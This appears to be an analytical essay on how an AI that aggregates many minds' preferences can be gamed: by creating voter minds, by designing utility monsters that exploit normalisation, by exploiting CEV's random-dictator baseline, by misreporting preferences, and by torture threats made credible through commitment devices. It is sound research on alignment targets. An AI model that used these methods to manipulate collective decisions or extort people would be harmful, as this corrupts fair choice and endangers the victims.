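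Giving up neutrality allows firmer rules. Bonifacio and Fioravanti discuss elections that choose a set of items, where each voter judges every item on its own merits. In these elections, accepting every item that anyone votes for is false-name-proof, and so is accepting only the items that everyone votes for. If we required unanimity to replace the current plan, no number of newcomers could replace A with B. But if the current plan were B, a single supporter could keep it against the wishes of the other 99.

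*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a less extreme way of favouring the status quo, which is to add imaginary votes for it. If A is the current plan and 21 fake voters support B, adding 21 imaginary votes for A lets it win by 81 to 61. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), genuine voters can still change the status quo if up to a third of the votes are fake. At that limit, there might be 100 genuine voters, 50 fake ones and 50 imaginary votes to offset them. If the fake voters also support the status quo, it has 100 votes, and the genuine voters can only tie even if they all vote against it. The method can also defeat a majority when nobody cheats. If B is the current plan, 21 imaginary votes raise its total from 40 to 61, and it beats A, which has 60.

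### Making extra identities costly

The results above assume that extra identities cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that a win is worth 1 to each voter, that the first vote is free, and that every further vote costs $c$. If A leads by $x_A$ votes to $x_B$, and both have some support, the most responsive neutral rule that is still false-name-proof gives A a chance of

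$$\tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B),$$

up to a maximum of 1. An additional vote raises a plan's chances by at most $c$, which is what it costs, so nobody gains by cheating. At 60 to 40, plan A has a 70% chance if $c$ is 0.01 and is certain to win if $c$ is 0.025. If voters' preferences are independent of one another, the rule almost always picks the majority's choice in a very large electorate, because the lead is then rarely small.

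But this assumes that cheats don't share their costs. If $k$ supporters split the price of an extra vote, each pays only $c/k$, so to remain safe the rule can let that vote raise their plan's chances by only $c/k$. At 60 to 40, plan A's chance falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + c\left(\tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{41} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{59}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.41c.$$

When $c$ is 0.025, this is 51%. An extra identity would have to cost about 1.2 times what victory is worth to a single voter for A to be certain of winning. B's forty backers would presumably share costs in this way.

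Bulk discounts on extra minds weaken the majority's advantage. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extend their rule to any pattern of costs. Suppose the first extra mind costs 0.3 to design and every further copy costs 0.001. Even if cheats act alone, A's chance of winning at 60 to 40 is only 52%. If every extra mind cost 0.3, A would be certain to win. Digital minds are probably closer to the first case, since designing one is likely to be much harder than copying it.

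### Why created minds are not fake identities

Another defence against false names is to check for them. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) studies systems that test whether selected reports come from different agents and discard some of those that don't. The 21 newcomers would pass this test. Each is a separate agent that sincerely prefers plan B. Meir and colleagues want their rule to reflect only the wishes of genuine voters, and the newcomers are genuine by that standard.

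If plan B wins by 61 to 60 because of fake votes, the count is wrong, and ignoring those votes corrects it while frustrating only the cheat's wishes. But if the 21 newcomers are real, the count is accurate, and ignoring them means ignoring what 21 minds want.

This also makes false-name-proofness less attractive as an ideal. Together with voluntary participation, it implies that a second supporter of A adds nothing to the first one's support. This may be a sensible precaution if the second supporter could be the first under another name, but it is a poor way to treat two different people. Conitzer's theorem applies to an aggregator that can't tell where votes come from. Vote sharing and cut-off dates avoid it by using information about each mind's origin, so they need a reliable record of who made whom and when, and a justification for treating minds differently because of their origin.

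### Equal status and unequal power

Counting only minds made before a cut-off date seems to violate what Shulman and Bostrom call ontogeny non-discrimination, the principle that a mind's origin alone doesn't affect its moral status. A mind made the day after the cut-off may be just like one made the day before.

They reply that equal status need not mean equal treatment or equal political power. For example, two patients may have the same status, but a hospital might give a life-saving treatment to the younger one, who has more to gain from it.

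Shulman and Bostrom support restrictions with a thought experiment in which humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. They argue that if we would accept such limits for humans, we may accept similar ones for digital minds.

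The analogy strongly supports bonds and permits, which restrict would-be parents before the offspring exist. It offers much less support for taking political power away from minds that already exist. If a faction illegally made 21 babies from garden debris, it would be hard to justify denying them the vote when they grew up, even if the faction benefited.

The case for sharing a vote is stronger for exact copies. The maker had one vote and chose to divide it, and every copy remembers making that choice, so no copy can complain that a stranger took away its vote. But this argument gets weaker as the copies become less alike, and it doesn't apply to a newly designed mind, which never agreed to divide a vote.

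The reply also works less well for a pure preference aggregator, which protects minds only by counting their preferences. It could give full weight to newcomers' wishes about their own treatment and less to their preference between plans A and B. B's backers could get around this by making minds that suffer unless B goes ahead.

### Who decides which additions are unfair?

Any of these rules needs a standard for telling legitimate additions, such as giving women the vote, from illegitimate ones. As Baum argues, the count can't supply that standard. Suppose everybody calls the creation of the 21 fair if it helps their side and unfair if it doesn't. The original hundred would condemn it 60 to 40, but a vote among all 121 would approve it 61 to 60.

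Baum describes three ways to judge a manipulation. The first is to check whether an existing social choice process, such as a democratic legislature, has forbidden it. This works only if the legislature acted before the minds were made. The second is to ask whether the manipulation improves or worsens the choice of who counts, or the way their values are measured and combined. But if all living minds should count, neither making more of them nor killing them violates that standard. The third is to apply an ethical theory that doesn't depend on anyone's vote. Killing is wrong under many such theories, but they are more likely to differ on whether it is wrong to create 21 contented minds.

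Baum rejects doing nothing as long as there is significant potential for manipulation. But since today's aggregators are mostly research projects, Baum recommends monitoring the technology and adding safeguards when they become necessary. Safeguards against created minds could then come too late, because if copying takes an afternoon, the new minds may already have a majority when someone proposes a rule against them.

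Designers could also have the machine maximise experienced welfare, such as happiness, instead of preference satisfaction. Baum admits that people might manipulate this too, by changing how much others can experience. A compromise would be to maximise total welfare but follow people's preferences wherever this would not reduce welfare much. If plans A and B were about equally good for welfare, the 21 newcomers would still decide. But if B would make the original hundred miserable, the welfare test would rule it out, unless B's backers had made enough minds whose happiness depended on B.

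## What happens when some of the preferences counted are extreme or hostile?

Limits on creating new minds don't affect the minds that already exist. In the example with one hundred minds, each mind has one unit at stake, so plan A beats plan B by 60 to 40. If one of B's backers had 22 units at stake instead, B would win by 61 to 60. That backer's strong preference would change the result without anyone creating a mind, lying or making a threat.

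### Utility monsters

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem for utilitarianism in 1974. He imagined utility monsters, beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. If only total utility matters, everyone else should apparently be sacrificed "in the monster's maw". Shulman and Bostrom consider the term potentially offensive and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

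The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. Designers of digital minds might not need to imagine such a life to create one. On a view that counts preferences, they could make a super-beneficiary by giving a mind preferences that are either very easy to satisfy or very strong.

Designers could easily build minds whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants a certain red button to be pressed at least once. Some philosophers would give no weight to such preferences, just as they give none to an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But designers could avoid this objection by giving a mind ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, then satisfying them with few resources in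 virtual reality.

A mind that only wants a button pressed poses little danger by itself, because one press satisfies it completely. Such minds become dangerous if the aggregator also thinks it good to add satisfied minds to the world. Suppose satisfying a human takes one unit of resources and satisfying a button-lover takes a thousandth of a unit. Each unit can then produce either one satisfied human or a thousand satisfied button-lovers, so the aggregator should use none of its resources on humans.

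Strong preferences are harder to build, because different minds' utilities have no common scale. If one backer is said to have 22 units at stake, the figure means nothing until the aggregator has normalised it. On the zero-to-one scale, a utility monster's best and worst outcomes are as far apart as anyone else's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* mentions this limit on such monsters' influence as one possible reason to normalise at all. If the aggregator also took signs of emotion into account, designers could build minds that showed more distress than any human whenever plan B failed.

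Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and because digital minds might create astronomical wealth, humans might find the compromise at least 90% as good as having everything. But an aggregator that maximises the total would still give the last 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries, since that raises the total slightly. Someone would have to settle the compromise beforehand and prevent the aggregator from changing it.

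### How one person can outvote billions

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals it would be safe to give a very powerful AI, argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that equalising the variance of everyone's utilities lets a single mind dominate. The argument concerns an AI that rescales utilities in this way and then maximises their sum. Methods that give everyone an equal say should at least prevent such dominance.

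The earlier example of Ann, who cared only about getting X, and Bob, whose utilities were evenly spread, shows how it works. With three options, Bob's stake was slightly larger and Ann lost. Now suppose there are $m$ options, and Ann gives X a utility of 1 and everything else 0. Her average utility is $1/m$, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $\sqrt{m-1}/m$. To bring this to 1, the aggregator has to multiply her utilities by

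$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m-1}} \approx \sqrt{m}.$$

The gap between X and everything else is therefore about $\sqrt{m}$ units for Ann, and it keeps growing as the list gets longer. For someone like Bob, the standard deviation settles at $1/\sqrt{12}$, so the distance from best to worst never exceeds $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5 units. Suppose $N$ people like Bob all think X is the worst option and agree on the best one. Choosing X costs them $\sqrt{12}\,N$ units between them and gains Ann $\sqrt{m}$, so Ann wins once

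$$m > 12N^2.$$

| Number of options | Ann's stake | Largest number of opponents she outvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 288 |
| $10^{21}$ | 32 billion | 9 billion |

To outvote the eight billion people now alive, Ann needs about $8 \times 10^{20}$ options. A plan that answers 70 separate yes-or-no questions has more possible versions than that, and a machine deciding the whole future would answer far more than 70. Cederborg reaches the same verdict on two related methods, under which Ann needs far fewer options. If the aggregator equalises the average distance from the median option, she needs about four times as many options as there are people. If it equalises the average difference between pairs of options, she needs about six times as many. Either way, 50 billion options would be enough.

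This result depends on how the aggregator counts options, because Ann's power comes from how rare X is. If X made up 1% of the options by the aggregator's measure, she would have a stake of ten units and could outvote only two people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who proposed variance normalisation, say it needs such a measure. They suggest weighting each option by the probability the decision-maker would have given it before learning anything about the world.

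Even listing an option more than once can change the result. Suppose the original example has four slightly different versions of Y, and neither Ann nor Bob cares which one happens. The gap between X and Y is now 2.68 units for Ann and 2.62 for Bob, so X wins. Bob loses because there are more versions of the option he prefers. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares normalisation methods and checks, among other properties, whether this kind of cloning affects their results.

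Cederborg replies that the way of counting hardly matters, because on any count an ordinary person has many nearly ideal futures and many nearly terrible ones, whereas Ann has only one that she likes at all. This is right about ordinary people, but Ann's stake still depends on how we count, and a menu of a hundred broad plans would leave her nearly powerless. Short menus have a different problem, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that an aggregator that normalises afresh for each menu can choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. They therefore prefer to normalise across all the decisions that might ever come up, which brings back the long list.

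It's also doubtful that anybody is quite like Ann, who is indifferent between paradise and hell as long as neither is exactly X. People with less extreme preferences have less power. For example, someone who would be content with one future in a million, and finds all the others equally bad, has a stake of about a thousand units. But even if no human is picky enough to outvote humanity, somebody could build a single mind that is.

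Variance normalisation can go wrong even without extremists. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a two-player example in which one player should expect to lose by joining the compromise, and so has no reason to join.

The zero-to-one scale removes Ann's advantage, since her stake is then one unit however many options there are. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives a version of this approach, which economists call relative utilitarianism, by giving everyone's utilities a range of the same length. But the approach favours a different sort of extremist. Suppose sixty minds prefer plan A to plan B, but can also imagine heavens and hells, so the gap between A and B is only a hundredth of their scale. Together they have 0.6 units at stake. A single mind that wants plan B and cares about nothing else has a full unit at stake, so it outweighs all sixty.

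Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar objection using moral theories. Sophie is almost sure that a form of utilitarianism is right, but gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door and asks where her family is. If each theory's values are put on a zero-to-one scale, the lie that would save her family is as bad under the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Under this method, Sophie must therefore tell the truth.

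### The parliament and the lottery

Bargaining might avoid these problems, because the parties don't need a common scale to make a deal. *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes an imaginary parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51% of the delegates would never have to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this.

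The supposed lottery gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. The largest group of delegates, 40 of the 100, cares only about human welfare and would choose the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. But the others object strongly to pork, some also object to clams, and nobody much minds the curry. The delegates would probably agree on curry, although it is the only acceptable option for just ten of them.

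Yudkowsky adopted the parliament for one version of coherent extrapolated volition, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. If these delegates can't agree, each votes for whatever their own person wants most. They therefore expect the outcome to be whatever one person, drawn by lot, would choose for everybody, which is called a random-dictator baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the baseline matters because no party will accept a deal that is worse for it than the baseline, and a party with little to gain from a deal is in a strong position to demand more.

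Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows that this baseline rewards people who want to hurt others. In the thought experiment, a tiny group of fanatics believes that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. They would vote for that punishment even if nobody offered them anything, whereas a threat is worth making only for what it might extract. The heretics' delegates believe that those few votes might win, so they agree to a lesser punishment to keep the fanatics from voting for the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be terrible if the machine can think of something far worse.

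Yudkowsky put numbers to the argument in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If the other 99% all want the same heaven, then for them the baseline is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

An outcome worth exactly zero is slightly better than this, so the 1% can claim all the world's resources in return for giving up hell, and the other delegates would still gain by accepting. But they would be giving up those resources to avoid a danger that doesn't exist, because the 99% would have won a real count.

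The same arithmetic works for groups of any size. If a fraction $f$ of the people are hostile, the baseline is worth nothing to the rest once hell is $(1-f)/f$ times as bad as heaven is good. A comment on Cederborg's post imagines five people, one of them a sadist, with cake and spanking as the only two goods. In that case, the baseline is worth nothing to the other four once a spanking is four times as bad as cake is good. A lone fanatic among eight billion people would need a hell about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good. If hell is worse than the threshold, the others will accept something worse than nothing. With 1% hostile and a hell 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, their baseline is −9.01, on a scale where heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0.

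The 1% might not get everything they could claim, however, since that depends on how the bargainers divide the gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the baseline, after raising each gain to the power of that party's weight. To apply it here, suppose the 1% would be just as happy with all the resources as with creating hell, and that everyone values resources in proportion to their amount. If hell is $h$ times as bad as heaven is good, their share of the resources comes to

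$$0.01 + 0.0001h.$$

They get 2% rather than everything when $h$ is 100, 11% when it is 1,000, and everything when it reaches 9,900. Yudkowsky's figures are therefore the most the others would concede, and a fair-minded negotiator might concede much less. But Cederborg's main point still holds. The more harm people want to do, the more they get, and $h$ has no limit if a machine can keep inventing worse punishments.

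Cederborg also explains that the flaw was easy to miss because Bostrom designed the parliament for moral theories in one person's head, where it would be very odd for one theory to require that another be tortured. Among billions of people, some are certain to want others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted the argument as more than enough reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline. The note adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, potentially including Yudkowsky, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

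Dropping the lottery would remove the fanatics' advantage, but it would also give absolute power to any united majority, however small. It may be better to change what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a baseline where nothing is done in that case. If doing nothing is worth zero to everybody, the same formula gives the 1% exactly 1% of the resources, however much harm they would like to do.

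### Ignoring hostile preferences

Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy, resentment and malice would also help. The political theorist Robert Goodin has called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. Suppose the parliament ignores the 1%'s wish for hell but still counts their wish to have all the resources. If one of them became dictator, everyone else would get nothing but would not be tortured. The baseline for the 99% rises from −0.01 to 0.99, so they no longer have any reason to give up more than 1% of what they want.

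The aggregator then has to decide which preferences are hostile. Cederborg's fanatics believe that justice requires heretics to suffer, and many ordinary people believe something similar about murderers. The fanatics don't think of themselves as sadists, so a filter that removed only the desire for cruelty for its own sake would keep their preferences. Removing every wish for anybody to suffer would exclude them, but it would also exclude common views about punishment.

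Ng, an economist who builds on Harsanyi's work, argues that social evaluation should ignore all concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious. This would be easier to apply because it doesn't require judging people's motives. It would mean ignoring a mother's wish for her sick child to recover, but not much is lost because the child's own wish to recover still counts.

Neither filter would stop Ann. If X is a galaxy full of statues, other people are merely in her way, and she has no ill will towards them or views about their welfare. To exclude her, the aggregator would have to ignore preferences it considers unreasonable, which gives a lot of power to whoever defines "unreasonable". Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, had a related worry about Harsanyi's refusal to count preferences that people form rashly or in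 great excitement, and called the resulting theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. This worry is more serious when the excluded preference is merely strange than when it is a wish to torture someone, because ignoring a wish to torture takes away nobody's control over their own life.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own repair gives everyone a say in which preferences about them count, even if they have no special influence over the machine. The aggregator counts a preference about someone only if it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The heretics would not approve of counting the fanatics' wish for hell, so the aggregator leaves it out of the negotiations, and the heretics' delegates no longer have to make concessions to prevent it.

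Cederborg argues that an aggregator with this rule no longer does what the group wants. In one example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person, each feels as strongly about it as he does, and the AI could change him without side effects. By any reasonable definition, the group's will is to change Dave, but Cederborg's rule requires the AI to leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both carry out a group's will and give individuals this protection, and that we should choose the protection.

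The example does show that the two aims conflict. Inclusion is also no longer unconditional under the rule, since the aggregator excludes a preference about Dave that billions of people hold. But most people would probably be glad to give up this much. A country that lets the majority decide on taxes but not on its citizens' religion makes a similar choice, and we usually still call it a democracy.

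It is less clear which preferences are about Steve. A wish to torture him plainly is, but a wish to flood the valley where he lives may not be. The exception for well-being could also readmit the preferences of some fanatics who sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, though Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the terms to prevent this. More seriously, the rule protects only the individuals whose wishes the machine consults. If the 1% wanted to create new minds and torture them, that preference would not be about anyone with a veto. People who care about suffering would still find that future horrifying, and their delegates would again have to make concessions to avoid it.

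It is also unclear how to apply the rule to Ann. She has a single utility function over whole futures, which assigns 1 to X and 0 to all the others. If Steve suffers in X, the function still has no separate part about him that the aggregator could remove. The aggregator could ignore her utility function entirely, but then Steve would have a veto over everything she wants. Cederborg says a safe design must give people influence over preferences about themselves, but does not say that this is sufficient.

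### Changes that harm nobody

Another proposal keeps the random-dictator baseline but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make nobody worse off. Torturing the heretics makes them worse off, so the fanatics could never vote for it.

Cederborg objects that for a large group of people, no such change exists. Two people are enough to rule out every option. One believes that a world where a powerful machine leaves heretics unpunished is worse than a world without the machine. The other is a heretic. If the machine punishes the heretic, it harms the second person, and if it doesn't, it harms the first. Doing nothing also harms the first person, because it leaves heretics unpunished. Cederborg therefore calls the proposal incoherent, since it leaves the delegates with nothing to choose from.

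Whether the list is completely empty depends on what we compare each option with. If we compare it with what would happen if the existing machine did nothing, the list contains at least the option of doing nothing, which harms nobody by definition. But doing nothing would not cure any diseases. If each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of being made worse off by a particular cure, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would be able to block it. In a group of a hundred, almost certainly nobody could block it, so the test can work well in small groups and still be useless for humanity.

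Economists describe some real policies as Pareto improvements, but they usually look only at people's own incomes and consumption, not at whether a tax cut distresses someone who wants heretics to be poor. An aggregator could also ignore such distress when deciding who is worse off. Many options would then count as Pareto improvements, but mostly because hostile preferences had been excluded, and the aggregator would again have to say which preferences are hostile.

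A veto can also be valuable to the person who holds it. Suppose that other people's happiness makes someone miserable, but enough money would make up for it. Under a rule that nobody may end up worse off, the others have to pay this person, and the more this person hates to see them happy, the more they have to pay.

### Pretending to be extreme

The extreme preferences discussed so far have been sincere. If the aggregator relies on what people report, people without such preferences can get the same advantages by lying. With a thousand options and variance normalisation, someone with evenly spread utilities can increase their influence about ninefold by claiming to care only about their favourite. If everybody does this, everyone's stakes are the same size, and the option with the most supporters wins, as in an ordinary vote.

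The zero-to-one scale has a similar weakness. Suppose the hundred minds can also choose a compromise, C. The sixty who favour A give A a utility of 1, C 0.5 and B 0. The forty who favour B give B 1, C 0.8 and A 0. If all are honest, C wins with a total of 62, against 60 for A and 40 for B. But if just five of the sixty claim that C is worth nothing to them, its total falls to 59.5 and A wins. The forty could put C ahead again by claiming that it is as good as B, but A would win if enough of the sixty also lied. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, A beats C by 60 to 40.

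In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule has this problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that doesn't use chance, allows voters to have any preferences, and can produce at least three different outcomes. Under such a rule, either one voter always decides the result, or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't show how often these opportunities arise or how much anyone gains from them. It doesn't apply when plans A and B are the only options, and in that case nobody gains under majority rule by voting for the plan they like less.

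A rule that uses chance can remove the reason to lie. If the aggregator draws one ballot at random and follows it, a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case its owner will want it to be honest. But this is the same random dictatorship that gave the fanatics their power, and it would sometimes create a real hell.

Newberry and Ord suggest that an imaginary parliament could avoid misreporting, because its designer can stipulate what the delegates know. CEV would avoid it by working out what people want instead of asking them. Lying to such a machine would be pointless, but people could still benefit from having different preferences. Someone who expects a parliament with a random-dictator baseline could gain by raising children who sincerely hate outsiders. Someone who expects variance normalisation could gain by building a mind like Ann's.

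## How does a threat of torture work against someone who counts everyone's welfare?

Suppose somebody demands resources from an aggregator and threatens to torture a stranger if it refuses. Excluding hostile preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, would not protect the aggregator. Even if it gave no weight to what the threatener wants, it would still have a reason to comply, because the stranger's preference not to suffer counts in full.

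An extortionist usually needs a hold over something the target values. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that kidnappers can't expect a ransom unless they can reach the victim's friends or relatives. But someone who counts everyone's welfare cares about every possible victim, so the extortionist can seize whoever is easiest to catch, or even create victims. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless the listener hands over five dollars.

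### What the aggregator will pay

Suppose that paying costs other people 1,000 units and gives the threatener 600. An aggregator that maximises the total counts the 600 as a benefit like any other, so for it paying is a net loss of only 400. The torture would cost 1,000,000 units. If the aggregator decides each case separately and thinks the threatener will carry out the torture with probability $p$, it pays whenever

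$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 400, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 0.04\%.$$

More precisely, $p$ is how much a refusal raises the probability of torture, compared with paying. If the probability is 1% after a refusal and 0.97% after a payment, paying reduces it by only 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to be worth 400 units.

A target who cared about everyone except the threatener would count giving in as a loss of 1,000 units, and so would give in only if the probability of torture were above 0.1%. If the threatener gained the full 1,000 units that others lost, total welfare would stay the same, so a target who also counted the threatener's welfare would give in at any probability above zero.

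A threatener who understands this can demand much more than 1,000 units. If 60% of what others lose always reaches the threatener, and the aggregator thinks there is a 1% chance of torture, the aggregator will let others lose up to 25,000 units.

The forty minds that prefer plan B could use the same method. Choosing B instead of A lowers the total by 20 units, so if they threaten a million units of torture, the aggregator chooses B once it thinks the chance that they will carry out the threat exceeds 0.002%. But A's backers can make the same threat. If both threats are equally believable, they cancel out and the aggregator goes back to A, which gives B's backers a reason to threaten something worse.

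Baumann calls this a threat auction in the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, and tentatively expects these auctions to work badly for the threateners, because a target who faces many of them has more reason to refuse them all. An aggregator that must choose between A and B doesn't have that option, since either plan defies one side.

### Why a threatener would normally back down

Some apparent threats only tell the other side what the speaker would do anyway. A shopkeeper who says she will cut her prices if a rival does may just be describing her own interests. Schelling was more interested in threats to do something that the threatener would have no incentive to do, either before or after the other side refuses. The threatener wants the threat to work, and would only be worse off for carrying it out.

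Suppose the threatener would lose 50 of the million units by carrying out the torture, through effort and risk of punishment. Once the aggregator has refused, a rational threatener walks away, because walking away loses nothing. If the aggregator can predict this, it refuses, so making the threat is pointless.

Game theorists needed a special concept to reach this conclusion because their standard one, the Nash equilibrium, allows the threat to succeed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In one such equilibrium, the threatener is resolved to torture after any refusal, and the aggregator pays. The threatener loses nothing by this resolve because the aggregator never refuses, and the aggregator can't do better by refusing because the torture would follow.

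Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965, called subgame perfection. The strategies must also form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that starts from a later decision, even one the players never reach. Torturing after a refusal fails this test because the threatener would do better to walk away. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Schelling's work on credible commitments inspired the idea, which eliminates many equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

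This should reassure a target who needs strong evidence before giving in, but an aggregator in the torture case gives in when the chance of torture is only one in 2,500. Subgame perfection implies a probability of zero only if the aggregator is certain that the threatener is rational and that carrying out the torture would leave them worse off. The aggregator will still give in if it thinks that one in 2,000 such threateners is angry, confused or proud enough to go ahead.

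### How threats become credible

A threatener can also remove the option of backing down. The Academy's example is a general who burns the bridges behind him so that the enemy knows his troops can't retreat. Schelling suggests signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. His principle is to leave the other side with the last clear chance to avoid disaster. If one driver speeds up until she can no longer stop, and the other driver sees this, the other driver has to yield to avoid a crash.

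The more certain a threatener is to punish a refusal, the less likely the punishment is to happen, because the aggregator is more likely to give in. But if the aggregator has irreversibly committed to refusing, or never learns of the threatener's commitment to punish, the torture takes place even though nobody gains from it.

Schelling also recommended threats that leave something to chance. A country might deter an invader by letting a crisis slip partly out of control, without promising certain war. The Academy explains that such threats are easier to believe because the threatener expects to lose less by carrying them out. Against an aggregator, the threatener needs to risk very little. Suppose it sets up a machine with a one-in-2,000 chance of starting the torture after a refusal. The threatener then expects to lose 0.025 units if the aggregator refuses, while the aggregator expects to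 lose 500, so it gives up the 400.

Reputation can also restore credibility, because carrying out one threat may make the next victim more likely to give in. In this example, the threatener loses 50 units by carrying out the torture and gains 600 from a successful threat. The threatener therefore expects to gain overall if the torture raises the chance of one later success by more than about 8 percentage points. Baumann notes that reputation can also hurt the threatener, since people may refuse to trade with a known extortionist, and expects this effect to be stronger in most cases. The mafia and school bullies may be exceptions.

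A threatener who enjoys cruelty doesn't need these devices. If they would gain 100 units from the torture, the aggregator has no reason to expect them to back down. Strictly speaking, this is a sincerely hostile preference rather than a threat, because they would want to torture the victim even with no hope of payment. Paying them is also less useful, because they could take the 600 units, torture the victim anyway and end up with 700. The aggregator therefore needs a reason to believe their promise to stop. Other threateners might pretend to be cruel or vengeful, though Schelling thought this would be easiest for people who really were vengeful.

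### When extortion pays

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three ratios for judging whether extortion is likely to work. In the main example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. The ratios are:

- $r_1$, what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. For Alice this is 1,000/500, or 2.
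- $r_2$, what the target loses by paying, divided by how much worse the threatened harm would be than paying. For Bob this is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- $t$, the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener, which is 10,000/500, or 20.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if $r_1$ and $t$ are above 1 and $r_2$ is below 1. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, $r_1$ would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, $r_2$ would rise to 9 and Bob would have little reason to pay.

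Two of these rules of thumb follow from expected values. Bob should pay if the chance that Alice presses the button is above $r_2/(1+r_2)$, which is 10%. If Alice is committed to pressing it after a refusal, she gains from making the threat when the chance that Bob pays is above $1/(1+r_1)$, or one in three. Each threshold is 50% when its ratio is 1.

| | Alice and Bob | Torture threat |
|---|---|---|
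| $r_1$ | 2 | 12 |
| $r_2$ | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| $t$ | 20 | 20,000 |
| Target pays if the chance of harm exceeds | 10% | 0.04% |
| Committed threatener gains if the chance of payment exceeds | 33% | 7.7% |

All three ratios are much more favourable to the torturer than to Alice. The torturer can also improve them by choosing victims who would suffer more or are easier to hurt.

Counterthreats can make extortion less attractive. Suppose Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. That reduces $r_1$ from 2 to 0.4 and $t$ from 20 to 4.4.

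An aggregator can also use this defence, but it counts the torturer's welfare too, so punishing the torturer by 5,000 units adds a loss of 5,000 units. Since the punishment can't undo the torture, the aggregator would have no reason to punish the last threatener it ever expected to meet. If others are watching, punishment is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected number of later tortures by at least 0.005. A guaranteed penalty of 5,000 units would reduce $r_1$ to about 0.12, and the torturer would need almost a 90% chance of payment to gain from the threat.

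Baumann also argues that extortion becomes harder when a threat offends powerful people who share the target's values. Torturing a well-known person would probably provoke a strong response, but torturing newly created digital minds might not if few other people care about them. An aggregator that counts every mind would then have few allies, which would make it an unusually good target. Baumann therefore particularly values a general disapproval of extortion, since people who didn't care about the victims might still oppose it.

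### Threats made during the count

If the procedure itself can cause the harm, a party may not need to hurt anybody outside it. In the imagined parliament with a random-dictator baseline, the 1% who sincerely wanted a hell for everyone else could demand large concessions. Suppose instead that the 1% just want all the resources, but announce that they will vote for hell unless they get their way. If the others believe them, the 1% can demand the same concessions as sincere fanatics.

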